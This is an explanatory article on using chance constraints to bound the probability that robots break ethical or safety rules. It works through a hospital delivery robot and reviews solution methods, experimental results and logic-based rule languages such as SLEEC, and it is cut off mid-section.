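# Bounding the risk of breaking ethical rules with chance constraints

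## Ethical rules as limits on the probability of a breach

A chance constraint is a condition in a decision problem that requires the probability of a stated event to stay at or below a set limit. Engineers use chance constraints when they cannot rule the event out. For example, a reservoir may overflow or a power grid may fall short of demand, and the planner must keep the probability of that low while still achieving the plan's goals.

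Chance constraints can also be applied to ethical rules. The constraint then limits the probability of a breach, meaning an outcome in which a machine breaks a rule such as "do not injure anyone", to a set number called the risk bound, written ε (epsilon). A machine that works among people does not control what they do, so nearly every useful action has some probability of leading to a breach. Under an absolute rule, its designers have no way to tell a reckless action from a careful one when both could lead to a breach.

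### A robot in a hospital corridor

*What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, says that these robots are already moving into homes and hospitals. One such robot might carry medicines along a hospital corridor under a single rule, to stay at least 1 m from any person. People sway sideways as they walk, and the robot's software cannot predict by how much. Suppose that a person's sway at the moment of passing is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 m.

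A probability distribution describes how likely each range of values of an uncertain quantity is. The normal distribution is the bell curve, in which small deviations from the average are common and large ones are rare. Its standard deviation measures the spread. About 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95% within two. With a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the person stays within 0.3 m of the expected line on about two passes in three, and within 0.6 m on about nineteen in twenty.

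The robot can choose only its planned distance, the gap between itself and the line it expects the person to walk. If the planned distance is exactly 1 m, any sway towards the robot breaks the rule, and that happens half the time. The probability of a breach falls quickly as the planned distance increases.

| Planned distance | Probability that the person comes within 1 m |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 50% |
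| 1.3 m | 16% |
| 1.6 m | 2.3% |
| 1.9 m | 0.13% |
| 2.2 m | 0.003% |

The probabilities in the right-hand column never reach zero, however far the table is extended, because a bell curve has no end. If the hospital requires a probability of exactly zero, no planned distance is feasible, meaning that none meets the constraint. A robot already in the corridor can't comply by standing still, because the person may sway towards it. The robot would comply only if it stayed locked in its charging room, where it could make no deliveries.

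Cutting off the bell curve would exclude unrealistic sways such as 5 m, but the cut-off is itself a guess. With a cut-off at 1 m, the model treats a planned distance of 2 m as perfectly safe, even though people stumble, step out of doorways and turn back for something they forgot. A cut-off large enough to cover all of that leaves no room to pass in an ordinary corridor.

Real robots get stuck in this way. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* describes the "freezing robot problem", in which the surroundings become so complex that the planning software rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies overcautious prediction as one cause. If the robot has to avoid every place each pedestrian might go, no clear path remains. Tolerating a small risk shrinks the areas it has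 to avoid but does not eliminate freezing. According to the same paper, even a robot that perfectly predicts each person's path can freeze if its model leaves out cooperation between people and the robot.

### Hard, soft and chance constraints

The demand for zero probability is a hard constraint, one that must hold in every outcome. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe a chance constraint as a compromise with that demand, which could be "too costly or even impossible" to meet. In its general form, the problem is to

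maximise f(x) subject to Pr(g(x, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here x is whatever the system chooses, in this case the planned distance. W is whatever it does not control, in this case the person's sway towards the robot. The function f gives the value of the task, such as the speed of delivery. The function g is a test for a breach: it comes out at zero or below when the robot keeps the rule, and above zero when the robot breaks it. For the corridor, g(x, W) = 1 − (x − W), the required metre minus the actual distance. If the robot plans for 1.6 m and the person sways 0.5 m towards it, the actual distance is 1.1 m, g is −0.1, and the rule holds. A sway of 0.7 m leaves 0.9 m, g is +0.1, and that is a breach. The whole line then reads: get as much done as possible, provided that the probability of keeping the rule is at least 1 − ε. (The letter varies. Nemirovski and Shapiro write α for the same quantity.)

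If ε is 0.01 (1%) for each person passed, a planned distance of 1.6 m violates the constraint and 1.9 m satisfies it, so the robot can move again.

A soft constraint instead penalizes a breach, and a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the robot can either pass someone now at 1.2 m, with a 25% probability of a breach, or wait 60 seconds until the corridor is clear. Its designers award one point for each second saved and deduct 500 for a breach. Passing gains 60 points but incurs an average penalty of about 125, so the robot waits. If the medicine is urgent and each second saved earns ten points, passing gains 600 points for the same average penalty, so the robot passes. The chance constraint rules out passing at 1.2 m in both cases, because the probability of a breach is above the limit.

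Whether the trade is a fault depends on the rule's purpose. If the one-metre distance is a courtesy, giving it up for an urgent delivery seems right, but if it protects frail patients from falls, it should be kept even on a busy afternoon.

Soft constraints are also hard to use in practice because the penalty weight is difficult to choose. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) showed this with simulated job applicants in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. They fitted a line that predicts aptitude from the quality of a résumé, with a penalty for erring in favour of one group over another. Halving the right weight left much more discrimination than they wanted, and doubling it made the predictions needlessly inaccurate. They could find the right weight only because they had made up the data and could generate as much as they liked, which an ordinary user could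 not do. They argue that it is easier for users to set a limit in units that mean something to them than to choose a weight that trades off two unlike things.

Thomas and colleagues point out that a chance constraint is strict in one respect. It restricts the choice to a fixed set of safe options, and no amount of benefit can justify an option outside that set. It does not guarantee the outcome on any given day.

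This strictness also has a drawback. Under a 1% limit, a planned distance with a 1.1% probability of breach is forbidden even when a patient's life depends on the delivery. Below the limit, the constraint has no effect, so a robot that scores points only for speed will go up to the full 1% even where a few extra centimetres would barely slow it. Designers can address this second problem by combining the constraint with a penalty. *TRACER* (2026), a planner for groups of robots moving among people, first discards every joint plan for which the probability of coming within a hard minimum distance of someone exceeds a set maximum. It then ranks the remaining plans, with a penalty for the largest shortfall from a longer, preferred distance. The planner uses the largest shortfall because an average over robots and moments could hide one near miss.

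### Two lines of work that met

The mathematics of chance constraints began in industrial planning. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, set out a method for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an example from industry. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, wrote that the method "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits". They mainly studied when such a problem can be converted into an ordinary one with no random quantities. Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, put the limit on the joint probability of several random events, so that a single number could cover a whole list of requirements. From 1970, András Prékopa worked out broad conditions under which the set of acceptable decisions is convex,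 with no gaps or dents, which makes the best one far easier to find.

None of this work concerned ethics, and the idea that a machine's ethics could consist of constraints on its actions has a separate origin in fiction. Isaac Asimov formulated his Laws of Robotics with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940, as Roger Clarke recounts, and they first appeared in the story "Runaround". A robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey orders unless they conflict with that law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. These are hard constraints in a fixed order of priority, and they don't involve probability. As an article in The Conversation retells the story, the robot Speedy gets caught between obeying an order and preserving itself, and goes round in circles until its custodians risk their own lives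 to trigger the first law.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues implemented this idea for armed robots in the ethical governor, a checkpoint between a robot's controller and its weapons. The governor holds prohibitions and obligations, written in formal logic, that its designers took from the laws of war and the mission's orders. It permits an attack only if the attack violates no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. It then searches for the weapon and release point that do the least collateral damage. In one simulation, a drone identified enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery inside its permitted zone. The governor blocked the strike because of the prohibition on attacks near cultural landmarks.

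This design accounts for uncertainty mainly at the start, when the robot identifies its target. The perception system assigns a degree of certainty to each possible target, and the robot may not strike one that falls below the mission's threshold. After that, the robot applies its logical rules as if the identification were certain. The threshold limits mistakes about what the target is, but it doesn't quantify the probability that the strike as a whole breaks a rule, for instance because a bystander walks into the blast area.

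*Agents, Bodies, Constraints, Dynamics, and Evolution* (Mackworth, 2009) came closer to chance constraints. In it, the computer scientist Alan Mackworth treats a robot's whole controller as a device for satisfying constraints in order of priority. A soccer robot built this way had four constraints: get the ball into view, centre it in the image, turn the body towards it, and reach it. Whenever a higher constraint failed, the controller restored it before returning to the lower ones. Mackworth offered the approach as a technical foundation for proposals in robot ethics, and *Architectures and Ethics for Robots* (2011) makes the same case. He called Asimov's laws naive because they rest on the assumption that engineers can predict what a robot's actions will lead to and check that it meets its requirements. He expected no complete guarantees for real robots, because of noisy sensors and outside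 disturbances, but wrote that "we do need within-epsilon guarantees".

Thomas and colleagues made the connection explicit with the example of a designer who wants a robot to obey Asimov's first law and must choose the neural network that will control it. The designer does not know which networks would lead the robot to hurt someone, so cannot list the safe ones in advance. Even with a penalty for harm, training can still settle on a harmful network. There may also be no network that is safe in every situation the robot could face tomorrow. A chance constraint replaces the first law with the weaker requirement that the chosen network will, with high probability, harm nobody tomorrow.

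The method still assumes that the designer knows how likely each possible world is, which Thomas and colleagues regard as its main weakness. Their own proposal, Seldonian algorithms, uses data to limit the probability that a learning algorithm returns an unsafe result. They write that their framework does not address how to give machines a sense of morality, and it does not guard against harms that the user never thought of.

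### What the probability is about

The W in the general form stands for uncertainty about facts, such as where a person will be in two seconds. The hospital's rule also raises uncertainty about meaning. It is unclear whether the metre is measured from the robot's edge or its centre, and whether the rule applies to a nurse who walks up to take medicine from the tray. Mackworth observes that Asimov's plots depend largely on this gap between literal and sensible readings, which exists because nobody has written the laws in a formal language. There is moral uncertainty too. Informed people can agree on every fact and definition and still disagree about whether it is wrong to brush past a visitor on the way to a cardiac arrest, and some philosophers object to any threshold of permitted risk.

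Chance constraints deal mainly with uncertainty about facts. Someone has to decide what counts as a breach before writing down the constraint function g, and measuring how people sway will not decide it. One can assign probabilities to rival readings of a rule, or to rival moral views, but those numbers would express somebody's confidence in an interpretation or moral view, and counting passes in a corridor could not confirm them.

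Even for facts alone, a risk bound has a definite meaning only if it specifies an event, a period, an environment model and a number. The environment model is the probability distribution, or set of distributions, that the designers assume for what the system does not control. In the example of the robot tomorrow, the event is harm to a human, the period is tomorrow, the model is the known distribution of possible worlds, and the number is the highest probability allowed.

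The period a limit covers is the easiest part to overlook. *HMPCC* (2025), a controller for teams of robots that spread out to cover an area, has almost the same constraint as the hospital robot. It keeps the probability that a robot comes closer to a person than a safety distance below a risk level. The controller applies this limit at each step of its look-ahead and relaxes it for the more distant steps. *TRACER* limits the probability that any robot comes too close to a given person at any step of the look-ahead, so a 1% limit is stricter there than it would be for one robot at one step. For the hospital robot, a 1% limit for each person passed also differs from a 1% limit for a whole day on the ward, so a manufacturer's claim of "99% safe" means very little if the period isn't given.

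## Choosing a single action under a chance constraint

The hospital robot has to choose one number, its planned distance x, that satisfies a condition about a probability. Solvers, the programs that search for the best option under a list of conditions, work most easily with inequalities between known numbers, so engineers try to rewrite the chance constraint as such an inequality. In the corridor example, this takes a few lines of algebra.

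The robot breaks the rule when the person's sway towards it, W, is larger than the room to spare, x − 1. The constraint is therefore

Pr(W > x − 1) ≤ ε.

Dividing W by its standard deviation of 0.3 m gives a standard normal quantity, one with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Let z be the value that such a quantity exceeds with probability exactly ε, which any statistical table lists. The constraint holds whenever (x − 1)/0.3 is at least z, or

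x ≥ 1 + 0.3z.

| Risk bound for each person passed | z | Smallest planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 1.49 m |
| 1% | 2.326 | 1.70 m |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 1.93 m |

The constraint no longer contains the random sway, only a safety margin of 0.3z metres on top of the required metre. Lowering the allowed risk from 5% to 1% adds about 20 cm to the margin, and lowering it to 0.1% adds about 23 cm more. These increases are small only because the tails of the bell curve thin out so quickly, and a distribution with fatter tails would require wider margins.

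The same formula works in two dimensions. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) applies it by measuring the spread of a person's position only along the straight line between the person and the robot, since small movements at right angles to that line barely change the distance between them.

Now suppose that the robot also chooses its speed, v, and that its steering drifts sideways by a random amount that grows with speed. The drift is normal, with a standard deviation of 0.4 m at 1 m/s and half that at half the speed. If sway and drift are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, and the constraint becomes

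x ≥ 1 + z√(0.3² + (0.4v)²).

At 1 m/s the combined standard deviation is 0.5 m, and a 1% bound requires a planned distance of 2.16 m. At 0.5 m/s it requires 1.84 m. Slowing down therefore lets the robot plan a smaller distance, and the solver searches for the best combination of speed and distance.

This is a case of a general result. Take a linear constraint aᵀx ≤ b, in which x is a list of choices, a is a list of random coefficients, and aᵀx multiplies them pairwise and adds up the products. If the coefficients are jointly normal, with averages ā and covariance matrix Σ (a table of their variances and of how they vary together), then aᵀx is itself normal, and the chance constraint is equivalent to

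āᵀx + z√(xᵀΣx) ≤ b.

Mathematicians call this a second-order cone constraint, because the points where a length (the square root) stays below a linear expression form a cone. For any risk bound up to 50%, z is not negative, so the allowed set is convex. Standard solvers handle such problems quickly, even with thousands of variables.

### Why most cases are harder

Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that an efficient solution needs both a probability that is quick to compute and a convex allowed set. They call this combination "a rare commodity". The simplest case that has it is a single linear constraint with normally distributed coefficients.

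The probability of a breach is an integral, a sum over every outcome in which the robot breaks the rule, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For one sway, it is the area under the tail of a bell curve. For ten people who each move in two directions over twenty moments, it is an integral in 400 dimensions, which can usually be evaluated only by simulation. Small risks take many simulations to estimate. At a true breach rate of 0.1%, 10,000 simulated passes contain only about ten breaches, give or take three, and the solver needs a new estimate for every plan it considers. Even a single linear constraint can be intractable. If its coefficients are independent and uniformly distributed over intervals, no algorithm can compute the probability both quickly and to high accuracy unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of apparently hard problems has fast solutions.

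The other difficulty is that the set of allowed actions can have gaps. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor 2 m wide with a door on each side. As it passes, someone may step half a metre out of the left door or the right door, each with probability 0.8%, but never both. To stay 1 m away from that person, the robot must be at least 1.5 m from the wall they came from. Within half a metre of either wall, the robot is too close only to someone from the nearer door, so the risk is 0.8%. Anywhere between those two strips, it is too close to someone from either door, and the risk is 1.6%. A 1% bound therefore allows the strips beside the walls but not the space between them. A solver that improves a plan by small steps can get stuck beside one wall even if the other is better, and averaging two permitted plans can produce a forbidden one.

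Prékopa's theorem shows that the plans satisfying a chance constraint form a convex set if the distribution of outcomes is log-concave and the combinations of plan and outcome that keep the rule form a convex set. In a log-concave distribution, the likelihood of an outcome midway between two others is at least the square root of the product of their likelihoods. Normal and exponential distributions are log-concave, as are uniform distributions over convex regions.

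Any two permitted plans each keep the rule in a set of outcomes with probability at least 1 − ε. By convexity, the plan midway between them keeps the rule in every outcome midway between an outcome in one set and an outcome in the other. By log-concavity, the probability of these midway outcomes is at least the geometric mean of the two sets' probabilities, which is at least 1 − ε, so the midway plan is also permitted.

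The two doors violate the condition because their outcomes fall into separate clusters. Many ethical and safety rules also violate it. A robot may pass a person on the left or on the right but not straight through, so "keep out of the circle around this person" is not a convex requirement even when nothing is random. De Groot and colleagues replace the circle with a straight line that the robot must not cross, with the whole circle on the far side. This makes the requirement convex but stricter than the original rule.

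### Replacing the constraint with a stricter one

Nemirovski and Shapiro developed a general method for replacing a chance constraint with a safe convex approximation, which gives a problem that a solver can handle. Any action that satisfies the approximation also satisfies the original chance constraint, but the approximation excludes some actions that the original permits.

The method scores each outcome 1 if the robot breaks the rule (g is above zero) and 0 if it does not, so the average score is the probability of a breach. The jump from 0 to 1 spoils convexity, so the method replaces it with a convex curve, either smooth or bent, that never lies below the original score. This can only raise the average, so if the new average is at most ε, the true probability is too. The solver also adjusts the curve's scale, t, to make the overestimate as small as possible.

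Nemirovski and Shapiro showed that the tightest such curve is a bent line, max(0, 1 + g/t). The resulting constraint limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average of g over the worst ε share of outcomes. The average may be hard to compute, even for independent random quantities with simple distributions. An exponential curve, e^(g/t), overestimates the risk more, but a formula often gives its average directly. Nemirovski and Shapiro call the result the Bernstein approximation. For the corridor with normally distributed sway and a 1% bound, the three versions give the following results.

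| Constraint used | Planned distance | True probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 1.70 m | 1% |
| Bent line | 1.80 m | 0.39% |
| Exponential curve | 1.91 m | 0.12% |

If the corridor is wide enough, the robot loses only a few centimetres of space. If the greatest distance it can keep is 1.75 m, however, neither approximation allows a feasible plan, so the robot waits even though the hospital's rule would let it pass. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) notes that a tightened problem can lack a solution when the original has one, and it separately reports the share of problems for which the planner finds a plan.

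### Counting breaches in a sample

Sample average approximation estimates the probability by counting. The planner draws N random outcomes from the environment model, here simulated sways, and requires that the plan break the rule in at most εN of them. With 1,000 samples and a 1% bound, the plan may break the rule in at most ten. When the robot chooses only a distance, the planner can easily find the best one by sorting the sways, ignoring the ten largest, and keeping the robot clear of the eleventh.

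With several choices to make, it is no longer obvious which ten samples to ignore, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick them. Mixed-integer programming, which combines ordinary variables with whole-number ones, gives each sample a switch sᵢ that is either 0 or 1:

g(x, Wᵢ) ≤ M·sᵢ for every sample i, and s₁ + … + s_N ≤ εN.

M is a very large number, so setting a switch to 1 cancels the requirement for that sample. The second condition limits how many requirements the solver may cancel. The solver fixes a few switches and works out the best result that any setting of the others could achieve. If that result can't beat the best plan found so far, the solver discards every combination that includes those fixed settings. The final plan is optimal for the samples used, but finding it can take far too long for a moving robot.

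Counting also has a statistical flaw. In their paper on *CC-VPSTO*, a planning method for robots, Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025) show that the plain count gives only about 50% confidence that a plan's true risk is within the limit. A plan whose true risk is at the limit or just over it has fewer breaches than expected in roughly half of all samples. Searching for the fastest plan makes this worse, because the solver tends to choose one that had fewer breaches in the sample than its true risk would predict.

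They correct for this by lowering the number of breaches allowed. They choose the largest count k such that a plan right at the risk bound would show k or fewer breaches with probability at most β, where β is the acceptable probability of being misled and 1 − β is the confidence level. (Many authors write δ for β.) For a 5% bound and 95% confidence, 100 samples allow one breach instead of five, and 1,000 samples allow 38 instead of 50. For a 1% bound, 100 samples are too few for any threshold to work, because a plan with a true risk of 1% would show no breaches in 100 samples 37% of the time.

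CC-VPSTO also doesn't use the switches. It proposes a batch of trajectories, counts the breaches in each, adds a huge penalty to any with more than k, and draws the next batch from near the best ones. Strictly, the 95% holds only for a plan chosen without using the samples that test it, so Brudermüller and colleagues call the method a heuristic unless the user tests the finished plan on fresh samples.

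### Meeting the requirement in every sample

The scenario approach allows no breaches in the sample. In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) replaced the chance constraint with N ordinary constraints, one for each randomly drawn outcome, and solved the problem as if those were the only possible outcomes. They proved that with enough samples, the solution fails in only a small share of the outcomes outside the sample. The method needs no switches and no formula for the distribution, only a way to draw from it.

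How many samples are enough is easy to work out for the corridor. The robot draws N sways and picks the smallest planned distance that clears them all, which is 1 m plus the largest sway. Call the distance at which the true risk is exactly ε the critical distance. The robot's choice is too risky only if it falls short of the critical distance, and that happens only if every one of the N sways was small enough to be safe there. Each sway is that small with probability 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so all N are with probability (1 − ε)^N. To keep the probability of a bad choice at or below β, the robot needs

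(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, or N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 1% and β = one in a million, N must be at least 13.816/0.01005, which rounds up to 1,375. This argument does not depend on the bell curve, so the same number works for any continuous distribution of sways.

Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, extended the result to d choices. In a convex problem, at most d samples hold the solution in place, in the sense that removing one of them would change it. In the corridor, only the largest sway does. The probability that the solution's true risk exceeds ε is then at most

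Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i samples out of N. With d = 1 only the first term remains, and that is (1 − ε)^N. For some problems the formula is exact, so no better general bound is possible. With ten choices, a 1% risk bound and β at one in 100,000, it calls for 2,942 samples, whereas an earlier bound required 8,675.

The number of samples required still grows with the number of choices and in inverse proportion to the risk bound. Nemirovski and Shapiro raised this objection in 2006, using the formula then available, which required 285,063 samples for 200 choices, a 1% risk bound and 99% confidence. Campi and Garatti's formula reduces that to roughly 23,000, but a risk bound of one in a million would still require hundreds of millions. The convex approximations avoid this problem because their size does not depend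 on the risk bound, but they require more knowledge of the distribution.

The scenario approach is also cautious. With 1,375 samples, the robot's planned distance is typically near 2 m, when 1.70 m would do. Its true risk averages one in 1,376, about a fourteenth of what the hospital allows. Designers can reduce this excess caution somewhat by drawing more samples and discarding the most restrictive. In one example, with a 10% risk bound and β at one in a million, de Groot and colleagues raised the number of samples from 290 to 1,250 so they could discard up to 20. The plans achieved better objective values and varied less from one draw to the next.

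### Requested and achieved risk

Experiments with robot planners show how large the gap between the two can be. Brudermüller and colleagues planned 100,000 simulated paths per setting past an obstacle of uncertain position, and tested each path on 10,000 new positions of the obstacle. De Groot and colleagues simulated a mobile robot among walking pedestrians. Their planner used 1,237 samples for each four-second plan, and they checked the plans against 100,000 new sets of pedestrian movements. They compared it with a planner that divides the 5% equally among all combinations of person and time step and applies the margin formula to each. In both experiments the planner had the correct distribution.

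| Planner and setting | Requested bound for the whole plan | Achieved risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brudermüller and colleagues, 100 samples | 5% | 2.2% on average |
| Brudermüller and colleagues, 1,000 samples | 5% | 3.9% on average |
| de Groot and colleagues, 4 pedestrians | 5% | 1.1% at most |
| de Groot and colleagues, 8 pedestrians | 5% | 1.3% at most |
| Margin for each person and step, 8 pedestrians | 5% | 0.16% at most |

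In Brudermüller and colleagues' experiment, part of the gap comes from requiring 95% confidence, and more samples shrink that part. About 5% of the paths exceeded the 5% bound in both settings, as the 95% confidence level permits. The much larger gap in the last row comes from dividing the allowed risk into 160 separate limits, which assumes that breaches at neighbouring moments never overlap. The robot in that row took 18.3 seconds on average to cross the scene, compared with 15.6 seconds for de Groot and colleagues' own planner.

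The collision rate over a journey can also differ from the risk bound on each plan, because robots replan as they go. Brudermüller and colleagues tested CC-VPSTO among four or five moving obstacles, replanning four times a second, with 1,000 runs in each of three layouts. With a 5% bound on each plan, no run ended in a collision. They then had a real robot arm reach across a conveyor belt while a box on it reversed direction at random. Over 70 runs at a range of risk bounds, higher bounds made the arm faster, and collisions were far rarer than the bounds allowed. They attribute this mainly to the look-ahead: each plan covers three seconds, but the arm carries out only the first third of a second before replanning, so it avoids many collisions that were possible under the earlier plan.

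Replanning does not always help. When de Groot and colleagues let pedestrians turn suddenly to cross the robot's path, every plan kept within the 5% bound, yet three of 100 runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened when a pedestrian's turn changed the predictions so much that no feasible plan remained, and the robot froze.

The achieved risk can also be higher than the planner's estimate. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) simulated a robot driving along a corridor full of pedestrians, with a limit of 5% on the probability of a collision at each time step. They made the robot overstate or understate its uncertainty about its own position and about where people would go. In the densest crowd, the planner's average risk estimate ranged from 0.04% to 1.6%, depending on the setting, but the robot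 came closer than the permitted 0.8 m in 4.1% to 5.3% of time steps. The estimates were too low in all twelve combinations of crowd and setting. A limit on the planned risk therefore doesn't show that the achieved risk is within it when the model of the environment is wrong.

Caution did make the robot somewhat more reliable in those simulations, but it could also slow it down. In the densest crowd, when the robot overstated its uncertainty about people but not about itself, it reached its goal in 95% of runs, up from 88%. In a thinner crowd, the same change lengthened the average trip from 46 to 63 seconds without changing the success rate. *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. There, a robot with the longest look-ahead had no collisions in ten trials but ran out of time in four. With a shorter look-ahead, it reached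 the goal in 80% of trials and collided in the rest.

For an ethical rule, excess caution means that the robot enforces a stricter limit than the one the hospital chose. If the hospital accepted a 1% risk so that medicines would arrive on time, a planner that holds the risk to 0.1% delays medicines to provide protection the hospital didn't request. An operator might compensate by setting a looser bound, but the right correction depends on the surroundings. When De Groot and colleagues tried the margin formula with a full 5% risk for each person at each step, the risk of the whole plan reached 13% with four pedestrians and 23% with eight.

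In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023) add a check that makes a looser risk bound safer to use. Their robot runs three planners in parallel, with bounds of 5%, 10% and 20%, and estimates the risk of each finished plan separately. It follows the least cautious plan whose estimated risk is below 5%, and brakes if there is none. The estimate is the highest risk of hitting any one person at any one moment, so it can still understate the risk of the whole plan.

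## Rules written in logic and the solvers that compute how often they are broken

The hospital robot can lower its risk of breaking the one-metre rule by keeping a greater distance. Many hospital rules depend instead on yes-or-no facts. Suppose the robot may enter a patient's room only if the patient is awake and has given valid consent to robot deliveries. Distance doesn't affect this risk, so the robot can only find out more before it acts or stay outside. Designers write rules like this in logic, and solvers add up the probabilities of all the cases in which the robot would break them.

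### Rules with exceptions

Most practical rules have exceptions, and a formal version has to include them. Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, defined a language for such rules, known as SLEEC rules after the initials of the five adjectives. Each rule has a trigger and a response, followed by any number of exceptions that begin with "unless". Triggers and responses are events, such as a smoke alarm or an emergency call. Exceptions depend on measures, which are values the robot can look up at any time, such as whether someone is nearby. In this language, the room rule might be:

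when DeliveryDue then EnterRoom
unless (not patientAwake) then ReturnLater
unless (not consentValid) then AlertNurse

Even this short rule can be read in two ways if the patient is awake but has not consented. In the language described in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026), the outermost exception takes precedence, so the robot alerts a nurse. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) translates such rules into nested if-then-else code, in which a later exception matters only when the earlier one applies. That code would check consent only if the patient were asleep, so here the robot would go in. Merging the two exceptions into one, "unless ((not patientAwake) or (not consentValid)) then AlertNurse", gives the same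 result under both readings.

Rules can also conflict with each other or fail in cases nobody considered. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a home-care robot that must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. If the person does not assent, the robot must not call for four minutes. A second rule requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds just after someone on the floor has refused help, the robot can't obey both rules. The first rule also blocks the call for an unconscious person, who urgently needs help but can't assent.

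Software can find such faults before anyone builds the robot. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) describes a tool that tests whether any sequence of events satisfies a whole set of rules. In the corrected fall rule, the ban on calling lasts one minute and applies only if the person is responsive. The robot must therefore now be able to ask "Are you okay?" and detect whether the person answers.

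### Turning words into measurements

Some conditions are much harder to detect than an answer to a question. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) use a rule that a care robot should not open the curtains while the user is undressed, unless the user is "highly distressed". They infer distress from age, heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature. Each reading counts as low, medium or high to some degree between 0 and 1. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate from 90 to 153 beats per minute is medium and one above 180 is high. A table of if-then rules combines the readings into one score. In their example the score is 0.635, above their cut-off of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

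This translation loses part of the word's meaning. A fever can raise all three vital signs in a calm person, and a frightened person on heart medication may have a steady pulse. The cut-off also treats two nearly identical people differently if one scores 0.59 and the other 0.61.

The score measures how well the words "highly distressed" fit the readings, even when the readings are exact, so it is not a probability either. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the difference with clothes. In winter a person is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but a sundress counts fully as being dressed, while socks hardly count.

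A chance constraint requires an estimate of how often the robot opens the curtains when it should not. Nurses could provide one by judging a sample of cases and comparing their verdicts with the robot's. Their judgement would then define distress, and the score would be a fallible test for it.

Existing enforcement software does not account for this kind of error. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) enforced nine SLEEC rules on an assistive robot in a rehabilitation scenario, with negligible delay. Their software treats each condition, such as whether exercise has caused the patient physical problems, as either true or false, and does not represent the probability that the robot has misjudged the patient.

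Consent raises a similar problem. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewal only every few days or weeks, whereas a robot makes decisions within fractions of a second. In practice, the hospital robot would look up consent in a record, which may be out of date.

### Choices, chances and their order

Suppose the patient is awake on 70% of visits and consent is valid on 95%, independently of whether the patient is awake. The robot can see through a window in the door whether the patient is awake, but it can't tell whether the consent on record is still valid.

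*Stochastic Constraint Programming* (Walsh 2009, first version 2002) set out a general way to describe such problems. Decision variables are the planner's choices, such as whether to enter. Chance variables, which Walsh calls stochastic variables, take their values at random. The problem lists all the variables in the order they are settled, and a decision can depend only on what comes before it. The constraints must all hold together with probability at least θ, which is 1 − ε in the notation used for risk bounds. Because one threshold covers all the constraints, this is a joint chance constraint. *Confidence-based Reasoning in Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2011) gives each constraint its own threshold instead.

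A solution is a policy, which Walsh represents as a tree. The tree has one branch at each decision, for the chosen option, and one branch for each possible value at each chance variable. Each path from the root to a leaf is one complete course of events. A leaf has a score of 1 if all the constraints hold on its path and 0 otherwise. The probability that the policy keeps the rules is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the probability of its path.

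Walsh's example is a publisher that sells between 100 and 105 copies of a book each quarter, with each number equally likely. The publisher wants at least an 80% probability of meeting demand in every quarter. One policy for two quarters is to print 104 copies for the first. If the first quarter's sales are 100, the publisher prints 100 more copies for the second, and otherwise it prints one more copy than it has just sold. This policy fails in seven of the 36 equally likely combinations of sales, so it succeeds with a probability of 80.6%. A fixed plan would have to set the second print run before the first quarter's sales were known.

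If the robot enters the room without looking, it keeps the rule only if the patient is awake and consent is valid. The probability of that is 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5%, so the robot breaks the rule on 33.5% of visits. If it looks first and enters only when the patient is awake, the tree has three leaves.

| Course of events | Probability | Rule kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient asleep, robot stays out | 30% | Yes |
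| Patient awake, consent valid, robot enters | 66.5% | Yes |
| Patient awake, consent invalid, robot enters | 3.5% | No |

The policy follows the rule on 96.5% of visits. Never entering would follow it on 100%, so a solver that only has to meet the threshold could return a policy that makes no deliveries. Walsh's optimisation version avoids this by adding a quantity to minimise or maximise, in this case the number of deliveries.

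Stochastic satisfiability is a close relative in which every variable is true or false and one logical formula contains all the constraints. Littman, Majercik and Pitassi (2001), in *Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*, connected it to planning under uncertainty and gave algorithms for solving it. The room problem without a check looks like this:

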